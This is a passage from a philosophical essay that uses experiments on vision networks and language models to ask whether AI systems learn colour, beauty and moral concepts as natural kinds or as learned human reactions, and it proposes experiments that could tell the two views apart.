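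Psychopathy is a weaker test than blindness because it is a matter of degree. Many of the 109 offenders presumably felt some sympathy, and all of them must have heard people condemn violence since childhood. The task also uses clear cases, which someone could learn almost like a list. A harder test would include acts like the nurse's silence, where people who know all the facts still disagree. Still, the evidence suggests that someone whose sympathy is weak can learn from other people's reactions to sort the clear cases, as the anthropologist learned to apply "chaste".

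### Colour categories in networks

Networks that have never read a colour word are a harder case for the objection. In 2022, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues took a network that had learned to recognise objects in photographs and trained only a new final layer to sort colours. They trained this layer on a few narrow bands of the spectrum and tested it on the hues in between. When they moved the bands, the borders between the categories stayed in roughly the same places, and the categories resembled human ones. The network seemed to have already divided up the spectrum while learning to recognise objects.

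The match with human vision is only partial. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) found that networks often differed sharply from people over how similar two colours are. The two results are compatible, because a network can group hues roughly as people do but place them at different distances from each other. Similarly, networks can share neighbours without sharing a global pattern. There is also some dispute about how far people share colour categories. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (2026) explains that different languages divide the same continuous spectrum differently, and that researchers still argue about how much this affects what speakers see.

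*Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026) reports that GPT-4's ratings of how well colours go with concepts correlate strongly with people's, and explains this by saying that the associations are latent in the language and images on the web. Hauptman and colleagues mention that smaller models may wrongly answer that bananas are green, because writers tend to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual. These results don't weaken the objection, because a language model learns from what people say about colour.

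The vision network is a problem for the objection. If colour is response-dependent, and a network comes close to human colour categories by learning to recognise objects, then response-dependence alone does not prevent convergence. Defenders of the objection can reply that people named the objects, and that human vision had already shaped the photographs, as it had in Huh and colleagues' comparison of colours. One could test the second point by training a network on photographs from a camera with the colour sensitivity of a bee's eye. If the borders between its colour categories moved, much of the first network's agreement with people would be due to the camera.

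But if the color borders stayed where they were, the most likely explanation would be that they are useful. Separating red from green helps an animal find ripe fruit among leaves, and it helps a network tell a tomato from a lime. People's responses could still determine what counts as red, even if a learner that never modelled those responses drew nearly the same border because it was useful for the learner's own task. Response-dependence is a claim about what makes a case count as red or cruel, and by itself it doesn't determine who could find the boundary.

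The second premise of the objection is therefore too strong. A learner needs to model the responders only when their responses follow distinctions the learner has no other reason to draw. Each value concept has to be checked separately to see whether it depends on such distinctions. On the uninhabited island, for example, a learner had a reason to represent harm but none to single out cruelty.

### Predicting feelings from pictures

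*The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. The researchers studied 180 vision networks, 160 of which had learned from images alone, using two sets of pictures that people had already rated. The OASIS set has 900 pictures of people, animals, objects and scenes. For this set, 822 people had rated arousal (how stirring a picture is) and valence (how pleasant it is), and another 751 had rated beauty. The second set, collected by Edward Vessel, has more than 500 pictures of art, faces, landscapes and buildings, rated only for beauty.

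The procedure was the same for every network:

1. Show the network a picture and record its internal activity at each layer.
2. Where a layer produces a very long list of numbers, compress it to 5,830.
3. Fit a linear readout, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so that the total comes as close as possible to people's average rating.
4. Leave one picture out of the fitting, predict its rating, and repeat until every picture has had its turn.
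5. Correlate the predictions with the real averages, and keep the layer that predicts best.

The square of this correlation is the share of the variance, or differences between the pictures' ratings, that the predictions account for. Even a very good readout can't account for all of it, because an average from a limited number of people is partly luck, and another group would give slightly different averages. Conwell and colleagues estimated this luck by repeatedly splitting the raters into two halves and correlating the halves' averages, with a correction for the smaller size of each half. They then calculated

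share of explainable variance = (correlation of predictions with ratings)² / (correlation between halves)²

For beauty in the Vessel set, the two correlations were 0.671 and 0.862. Their squares are 0.45 and 0.74, and the first is about 61% of the second. The table shows the averages for the 72 networks trained to recognize objects. For comparison, it also shows how well one person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's.

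| Rating | One person with the others | Networks' predictions | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal (OASIS) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 51% |
| Valence (OASIS) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 45% |
| Beauty (OASIS) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 57% |
| Beauty (Vessel) | 0.46 | 0.67 | 61% |

The overall average was 54%, and the best network that had learned from images alone reached 73%. The formula overstates these percentages a little. Even a perfect prediction of the true average would explain only 86% of the variance in the Vessel ratings, so there is a good case for dividing by 0.862 without squaring it. That would reduce 61% to about 52%, and the overall average to about 51%. The OASIS figures would hardly change, because the halves agreed almost perfectly there.

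Training clearly affected how well the networks predicted people's ratings. Conwell and colleagues compared each of the 72 networks with an untrained copy whose settings were still random, and no copy did better than its trained counterpart on any of the ratings. Among 24 networks with the same design and training pictures but different training tasks, those trained to recognise objects and scenes predicted feelings best. The deepest layers, which carry the most complex information, did better than the early ones.

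Twenty-two networks trained on the same kind of photographs without object labels predicted the ratings as well as networks trained with labels. Both kinds of network may still succeed simply because they pick up what is in a picture, and people's feelings largely depend on what is in it. A network that can tell puppies from snakes already has much of the information needed to predict which pictures people will like. Conwell and colleagues accept that networks trained without labels may still learn such categories implicitly.

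Networks that had also learned from captions did better still. The best version of CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, reached 87%. But CLIP learned from 400 million pairs, and many of the captions probably contained phrases like "a beautiful sunset", so its data may have included people's reactions. When Conwell and colleagues compared networks that had learned from the same pictures, adding captions never raised the share by as much as five percentage points.

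### Who chose the direction

The readout got its weights from human ratings, so its predictions do not show that a vision network can identify beauty independently of anyone's feelings. Suppose a simple network records only how much water and how much rubbish a picture contains. If people like lakes and dislike litter, the readout will give water a positive weight and rubbish a negative one. If the ratings come instead from a species that likes rubbish and dislikes water, the same procedure will reverse the weights without any change to the network.

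This holds for the real networks too. If Conwell and colleagues had reversed every rating, so that the most beautiful picture became the ugliest, each weight would have changed sign and the accuracy would have been the same. The networks contain both a direction that fits human beauty ratings and its opposite. As in the example of the eight kinds of act, two learners can represent the same features and give them opposite labels.

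The study therefore shows that training a network on vision makes it much easier to predict people's ratings once they have supplied some. It doesn't show that a network would identify beauty without any ratings. Showing that would require a quantity that researchers could define before looking at ratings and that turned out to match beauty.

*Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* (Dibot, Tieo and colleagues, 2023) came close to this earlier. It tested the theory that people find things beautiful when their brains can process them easily. The study measured sparsity, the degree to which a picture strongly activates a few of a network's units and leaves the rest nearly inactive. Calculating sparsity requires no beauty ratings. In a single layer, it explained at most about 18% of the variance in ratings of faces or paintings, and usually far less. Combining 15 layers raised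 this to as much as 28%, but the weights for the layers again came from the ratings. Worse for the theory, more sparsity went with more beauty in some layers and with less in others, so a learner couldn't determine from the sparsity scores alone whether a higher score meant more beauty or less.

The readouts also don't seem to track a single property called beauty. Conwell and colleagues fitted readouts to one set of pictures and applied them to another. Readouts for landscapes carried over fairly well between two sets of landscapes, with correlations of about 0.45. Readouts for faces barely carried over to the OASIS pictures, with a correlation of about 0.06. Some loss is unsurprising, because faces vary in fewer ways than a general collection of pictures. But we would also expect this result if beautiful faces and beautiful pictures in general had little in common except that people like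 them.

The choice of pictures can matter as much as the choice of network. Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aesthetics without Semantics* that large collections come mostly from photography websites, where people rarely post ugly pictures. They built a more balanced collection of 10,426 images of natural scenes, with 100 ratings for each. Adding ugly pictures to a collection of mostly beautiful ones could weaken or reverse the relation between a visual feature and beauty. A readout can therefore do well on pictures like those it was trained on, but have learned a rule that fails or reverses on others.

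### Beauty ratings from language models

Language models can answer questions about a picture directly, without a readout. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 511 people on 347 photographs. Each person had rated the beauty of 18 of the photographs, chosen three emotions from a list of 32, and marked on a drawing of a body where they felt something. The models received similar questions.

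The models' average ratings were about 1.3 points higher than the human averages on a nine-point scale but otherwise followed them closely. They were nearer to those averages than a typical person's ratings were. Beauty was also linked to emotion in broadly similar ways. For both people and models, beautiful pictures went with joy and satisfaction, and ugly ones with disgust and disappointment. The models differed on a few emotions, such as awe, which was strongly linked to beauty in their answers but not in people's.

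In people, beauty was linked to sensations in the upper abdomen and nowhere else. Most of the models showed no such link, and instead reported weaker sensations in the hands and feet for more beautiful pictures. Abe and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe inner sensations precisely, so text contains little about them. They also mention that developers have trained some models not to imply that they have bodies. The difference may come partly from the method, since people clicked on a drawing while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. The three models were among the most advanced in June 2025, and newer ones might answer differently.

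If the difference is real, it matters which response the response schema uses, because these models predict the average R rather well when R is a judgement that something is beautiful, but badly when R is a feeling in the body. A system could give the usual verdict on nearly every picture and still have a poor model of what people feel when they look at it. It would be most likely to go wrong where the verdict and the feeling differ, such as when a gallery visitor praises a famous painting but feels little when she looks at it.

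### Whose taste an average represents

All these comparisons use average ratings, which are easier to predict than individual ones. When Conwell and colleagues fitted readouts to one person's beauty ratings at a time, the correlation averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.67 for the most predictable person to slightly below zero for the least. People with more typical tastes were easier to predict.

People can differ from the average by caring unusually strongly about a popular feature, or by disliking it. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tested which difference is more common, using ten collections of ratings from about 20,000 people. One statistical model let people give shared features more or less weight but never reverse them, and a more flexible model also allowed reversals. If the flexible model better predicted new people's judgements, that was a sign that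 some people dislike what others like.

Differences in weights were enough to explain how people's ratings of faces varied. In one collection, 60 people had each rated 5,500 faces, and none had tastes that ran against the group's overall. The 553 people who rated artworks differed most over abstract and figurative art, and 28% of them fell on the opposite side from the group as a whole. Preferences spread smoothly from one side to the other, so these people did not form a separate group. People agreed less about jokes than about anything else in the study, yet the more flexible model predicted their ratings only slightly better, so weak agreement doesn't have to involve reversals.

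The result for art also depended on who was asked. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, about 3% had tastes that ran against their group's overall, compared with nearly 10% in the first group. The artworks were the same, so they can't explain the difference, but Higashi could not tell whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale did.

So if S in the response schema is "people in general", a network that predicts the average has learned about a particular sample of people. That may be good enough for faces. For abstract art, its predictions would mislead more than a quarter of the first group about which pictures they would like. The remedy is more data about the people concerned, though it may not take much. In most of the collections, Higashi's models, after training on many other raters, needed as few as 10 to 20 of a new person's own ratings to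 predict that person's judgements better than the group average did.

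## What experiments on language models show about their evaluative concepts

The vision networks predicted people's feelings about pictures only after people had supplied some ratings. Language models have already been trained on more praise and blame than any experiment could supply, so when one of them sorts acts as people do, at least two hypotheses could explain it, and both may be partly true. On the natural-kind hypothesis, good acts share something that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of them, and the model has learned to detect it from descriptions of what people do and what happens next. On the learned-reaction hypothesis, the model has learned which acts people approve of from text in which they expressed their approval.

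Most of the evidence comes from studying models' internal activity. To find a direction for a concept, researchers typically take a model's average activity on one set of examples, such as good deeds, and subtract its average on a contrasting set, such as bad deeds. To test whether the model uses that direction, they remove it from the activity as the model runs and see which answers change.

### Morality in ratings of grammar and price

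People rarely confuse the goodness of a good deed with that of a good sentence. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models do. They took 17 sentences about acts that ranged from very bad to very good and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so that morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. They wrote a second set of 68 that described the same acts with an object in the background, priced at one of four levels. In one sentence, the narrator donates a kidney and notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist, and in another the watch is a $7,500 Omega.

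One group of people rated the first set for morality and another rated it for grammar, with about 41 ratings of each kind per sentence. The correlation between the morality and grammar ratings was only 0.05. In the open-weight model Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.46. The model gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence contains no errors.

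The table shows how closely some of the models' ratings followed people's moral ratings of the same acts. Ideally, the last two columns would be close to zero.

| Model | Moral ratings | Grammar ratings | Price ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (open) | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open) | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B (open) | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
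| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (closed) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The closed models rated grammar separately from morality, but morality affected these two models' price ratings. The influence was mostly one-way, since bad grammar hardly changed any model's moral ratings.

The price result is less secure than the grammar result. Cho and colleagues compared the models' answers with shop prices and did not ask people to rate the same sentences, so nobody knows whether a kidney donation would also make a watch seem more valuable to people. They also asked the models for the economic value of each sentence, so some models may have priced the deed instead of the watch.

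The researchers then intervened on the moral direction. Removing it had no reliable effect, so they reversed it by subtracting it twice, which turns a sentence's score of +3 along the direction into −3. Reversing the direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of scenarios. Its grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Its ratings of things like the size of animals did not change.

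So moral information was interfering with the other ratings. But the reversal doesn't show how the model would behave with no moral information, because the reversal may have helped by cancelling moral information that reached the answer by another route.

Cho and colleagues suspect that the confusion begins when models are trained on text that uses "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike. They found it both in models trained only to predict text and in models trained further to follow instructions. This explanation fits the learned-reaction hypothesis well because it traces the confusion to how people express approval. It doesn't exclude the natural-kind hypothesis, since a model could represent a real moral kind and that representation could still affect its ratings of grammar. On either hypothesis, a near-perfect match with people's moral ratings did not guarantee that a model separated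 moral goodness from other kinds of goodness as people do.

### The same machinery for many kinds of verdict

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models have separate machinery for moral judgement. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two. In one pair, comforting a crying child is morally better than mocking one, and in another, trimming the hedges of a historic mansion is aesthetically better than hacking them. Other pairs concerned prudence, manners or evidence. After five people who didn't know the purpose of the study checked the pairs, 227 remained.

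In each of 14 open-weight models, the researchers had already located ten attention heads that strongly affected moral verdicts. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers copied each head's output from the better phrase into the model's processing of the worse one and measured how far the verdict moved. The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the other pairs about conduct, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt ended in "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing set of moral test cases, disabling the ten heads removed 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads.

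The models could still tell the standards apart. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they chose the same standard as the human judges 81–92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Information about the standard had a small effect on their verdicts. In seven of the eight smaller models tested this way, removing a direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2–11%, and other verdicts by less or not at all.

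Liga and colleagues also give a reason for caution about claims to have found "moral" features in a model. Many of the features they located responded mainly to the word "morally". These features were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a phrase about conduct that contained the word, and they were nearly inactive for a phrase about conduct without it.

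A further test used pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt didn't contain "morally", the ten heads contributed as much to these verdicts as to verdicts about prudence or manners. Boyd might welcome this, since winning a raffle usually adds to a person's good. But the same heads also contribute to verdicts about hedges and citations, which have no obvious place in a cluster of human goods. In all these cases, though, people approve of one version and not the other, which slightly favours the learned-reaction hypothesis.

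The study provides only slight support, because it shows how the models produce a verdict, not what makes one act receive a better verdict than another. A teacher may use the same red pen to mark sums and essays, although different things make them right.

### Distinct moral directions with something in common

Other researchers have looked for distinctions within morality, often using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and sometimes adds liberty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, from January 2026, found a direction for each of the first five by contrasting descriptions of moral violations with other descriptions, including some of breaches of social convention. It then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

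For all five directions, in all seven models that had only learned to predict text, a post about the relevant concern outscored another post more than 55% of the time. That is a modest minimum, since guessing would give 50%. The distinctions therefore existed before developers trained the models to follow instructions, although that training changed their strength. The evidence that models use the directions is stronger, since adding a direction to a model's activity shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

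*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (August 2026) measured how similar the directions for different moral concerns are in the OLMo family of models. It fitted six readouts, each separating sentences about one moral concern from neutral sentences with a similar structure and topic. Two directions have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity between the six moral directions was 0.26, so they were distinct but had something in common. The average for six other concepts, including tense and grammatical number, was only 0.013.

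The common component appeared early in training. The average similarity rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 by step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000 as the moral concerns drew further apart.

The common component could still be emotional charge in general, which the study did not test. Testing this is more important because Liga and colleagues' raffle pairs suggest that a model may treat good conduct and good luck much the same. All the OLMo models also learned from similar text.

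Both hypotheses predict distinct moral directions. A model might have them because there are several kinds of human good and it represents each one, or because people write differently about betrayal and unfairness. The researchers also chose the categories themselves. When the OLMo study grouped moral sentences by the model's activity, without using the labels, the groups barely matched the theory's categories. The theory also predicts that care goes with fairness and liberty, but the model most often paired it with sanctity. The study's statistical test of this prediction was too weak to settle it, because there are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three.

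### Agreement that both hypotheses predict

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) obtained moral judgements from a model without human labels, by searching for the set of labels that was most coherent according to the model itself. Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on human labels, or better. But the models had already read people's judgements, so the method only avoids new human labels and doesn't answer the complaint that people always choose the direction.

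Evidence from systems in everyday use has similar limits. Anthropic's 2025 study *Values in the Wild* examined hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude models and catalogued 3,307 values they expressed. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many settings. Others depended on the topic, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in answers about controversial events.

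The study shows that a deployed system can apply a wide range of value concepts in fitting circumstances, something few laboratory tests show. But the researchers only observed conversations, without varying anything to find out why the values appeared, and they relied on a Claude model to identify those values. Anthropic had also trained the models to behave in certain ways, and users chose the topics.

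More agreement of this sort would do little to help researchers choose between the two hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses seem equally likely at first, and the chance of a close match with human ratings is 95% if the natural-kind hypothesis is true and 97% if the learned-reaction hypothesis is true. Finding the match changes the odds from even to 95:97. To learn more, researchers need a test on which the hypotheses make different predictions.

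### Familiar cases and new ones

A model can agree with people about familiar acts for reasons that fail on new ones. It might condemn acts that hurt someone for no good reason, or it might condemn acts whose descriptions resemble those of acts people have condemned. Under either rule, it would condemn a man who lashes his pony with a whip. If he lashes it with a blade of grass, the model would condemn him only under the second rule, because the description is similar but the pony isn't hurt.

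Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) used this example and 29 others in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They changed the meaning of scenarios from earlier research by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. Then they asked 374 people and four models to rate the original or altered acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
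|---|---|---|
| Lashing a pony with a whip | −1.96 | −3.58 |
| Lashing a pony with a blade of grass | −1.10 | −3.56 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 |

The correlation between people's and models' ratings was between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original acts, but between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered ones. When the wording changed, people's ratings moved by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42.

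The four models were old or small even in 2025, and current ones may well take the mosquito into account. The result still shows that a model can agree almost perfectly with people about familiar acts and yet judge new ones poorly. It is less useful as a test of moral understanding, because many of the altered acts are odd rather than difficult to judge, and people disagreed widely about most of them.

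Models also match people less well on realistic cases that divide opinion. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum, with an average of 32 human verdicts on each, and reworded the dilemmas to make it harder for models to rely on memory. They asked each model for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. The models came close to people where nearly everyone agreed, but in the most divided cases, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from people's by about 34 percentage points. For example, a gap of that size occurs if 16 of 32 people call an act acceptable but the model does so 27 times out of 32.

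This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because one person would probably give the same verdict all 32 times, and nobody would conclude that she had misunderstood the dilemma. The models' reasons are more telling. Their ten most common values made up about 82% of all the values in their explanations, compared with about 35% for people's ten most common values. The models may have learned the usual reasons for approval and blame better than the less common reasons that sometimes decide a case.

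Borderline verdicts are also less stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that small changes of wording had little effect on models' verdicts. Telling the story from another person's point of view, or asking for the explanation before the verdict, often changed the verdict on who was to blame. Most of the verdicts that changed were in cases that were already close.

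Agreement about a verdict can hide disagreement about the reasons for it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people, but rated the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. If the verdict in another case depended on whether the doctor had acted out of spite, such a model might well disagree with most people, even though its character rankings had matched theirs.

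### Experiments that could separate the hypotheses

Changing what a model learns from would tell us more than testing its answers again. The two hypotheses make different predictions about three kinds of experiment:

| Experiment | If the model finds a natural kind | If the model learns reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove evaluation from its text | It still learns to sort new acts from a few labels | It needs many more labels |
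| Use text from a community with different reactions | Its verdicts stay much the same, provided the text gets the facts right | Its verdicts follow the community's |
| Test unfamiliar acts on which informed people agree | It agrees with informed people | It agrees only if it has learned how people extend their reactions |

For the experiment in the first row, researchers could train two models that differ only in their training text. They would remove praise, blame, apologies and punishments from one model's text, and an equal amount of unrelated material, such as weather reports, from the other's. They would then give both models the same few acts labelled cruel or not cruel, and count how many labels each needed before it could classify new kinds of act.

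Researchers would find it hard to decide what to remove from the text. The word "murder" both describes an act and condemns it, and a plot in which the villain loses everything conveys a judgement without stating one. A child's anger at being hit is both a reaction to the act and one of its effects, so removing every reaction would also remove facts about harm. If a model trained on the altered text failed, researchers might not know whether the missing reactions or the missing facts were the cause. Success would be easier to interpret if few reactions remained in the text.

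No published experiment appears to have removed evaluative language in this way. The nearest is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which filtered discussion of AI out of training text. Filtering made little further difference when favourable synthetic text about AI was also added. However, the study concerned how models behave, and its filter left ordinary praise and blame in place.

Models that learned from a different community already exist, because several groups have trained models only on old texts. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one trained on English published before 1931. Its download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a modern model with the same design and amount of training computation, for controlled comparisons. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built another from text written before 1913.

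Researchers could ask the old model and its modern twin about acts on which opinion has changed, such as caning a schoolboy for bad spelling. If both models predicted equally well how the boy would feel and how he would do at school afterwards, but only the modern one condemned the caning, that would favour the learned-reaction hypothesis. If the old model also condemned it, although most of the writers it learned from approved, that would favour the natural-kind hypothesis. Researchers need to compare the predictions because a naturalist could otherwise say that writers in 1930 were wrong about the effects of caning. Agreement that it is cruel to burn a cat for fun would show little, since writers in both periods condemned it.

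The chat version of the old model would be a poor choice for this test, because its developers used another language model to judge its answers, and this may have introduced modern attitudes. Even the basic version may not represent any particular community. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, warns that models trained on old text might still have difficulty producing text from a specific point of view.

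There is a little evidence that such models pick up a community's reactions. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text printed before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", the smaller of two models continued with a hostile stereotype common in newspapers of the time. Given a neutral opening, the larger model wrote an ordinary birth notice. These are single samples, and they show that a model can continue a prejudiced article, not that it applies the prejudice when it judges an act.

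The experiment in the last row needs cases that are new to the model but clear to people who understand them. One example is a device that silences a crying baby without relieving its hunger or pain. People who understood it would presumably agree that switching it on and going to bed is cruel. They would probably not object to a version that keeps the noise from the neighbours but still wakes the parents. A model that relied on familiar wording might treat the two alike. Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios come close to this design, but people did not agree about enough of them.

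Success on such cases wouldn't by itself support the natural-kind hypothesis, because a model that understands people well could predict their reactions to the device. The most informative experiment would therefore give the unfamiliar cases to the model that had never read any praise or blame. If that model could tell the two devices apart as informed people do after seeing only a few labelled acts, it could not have learned the distinction from reactions in its text, though the labels would still have come from people.
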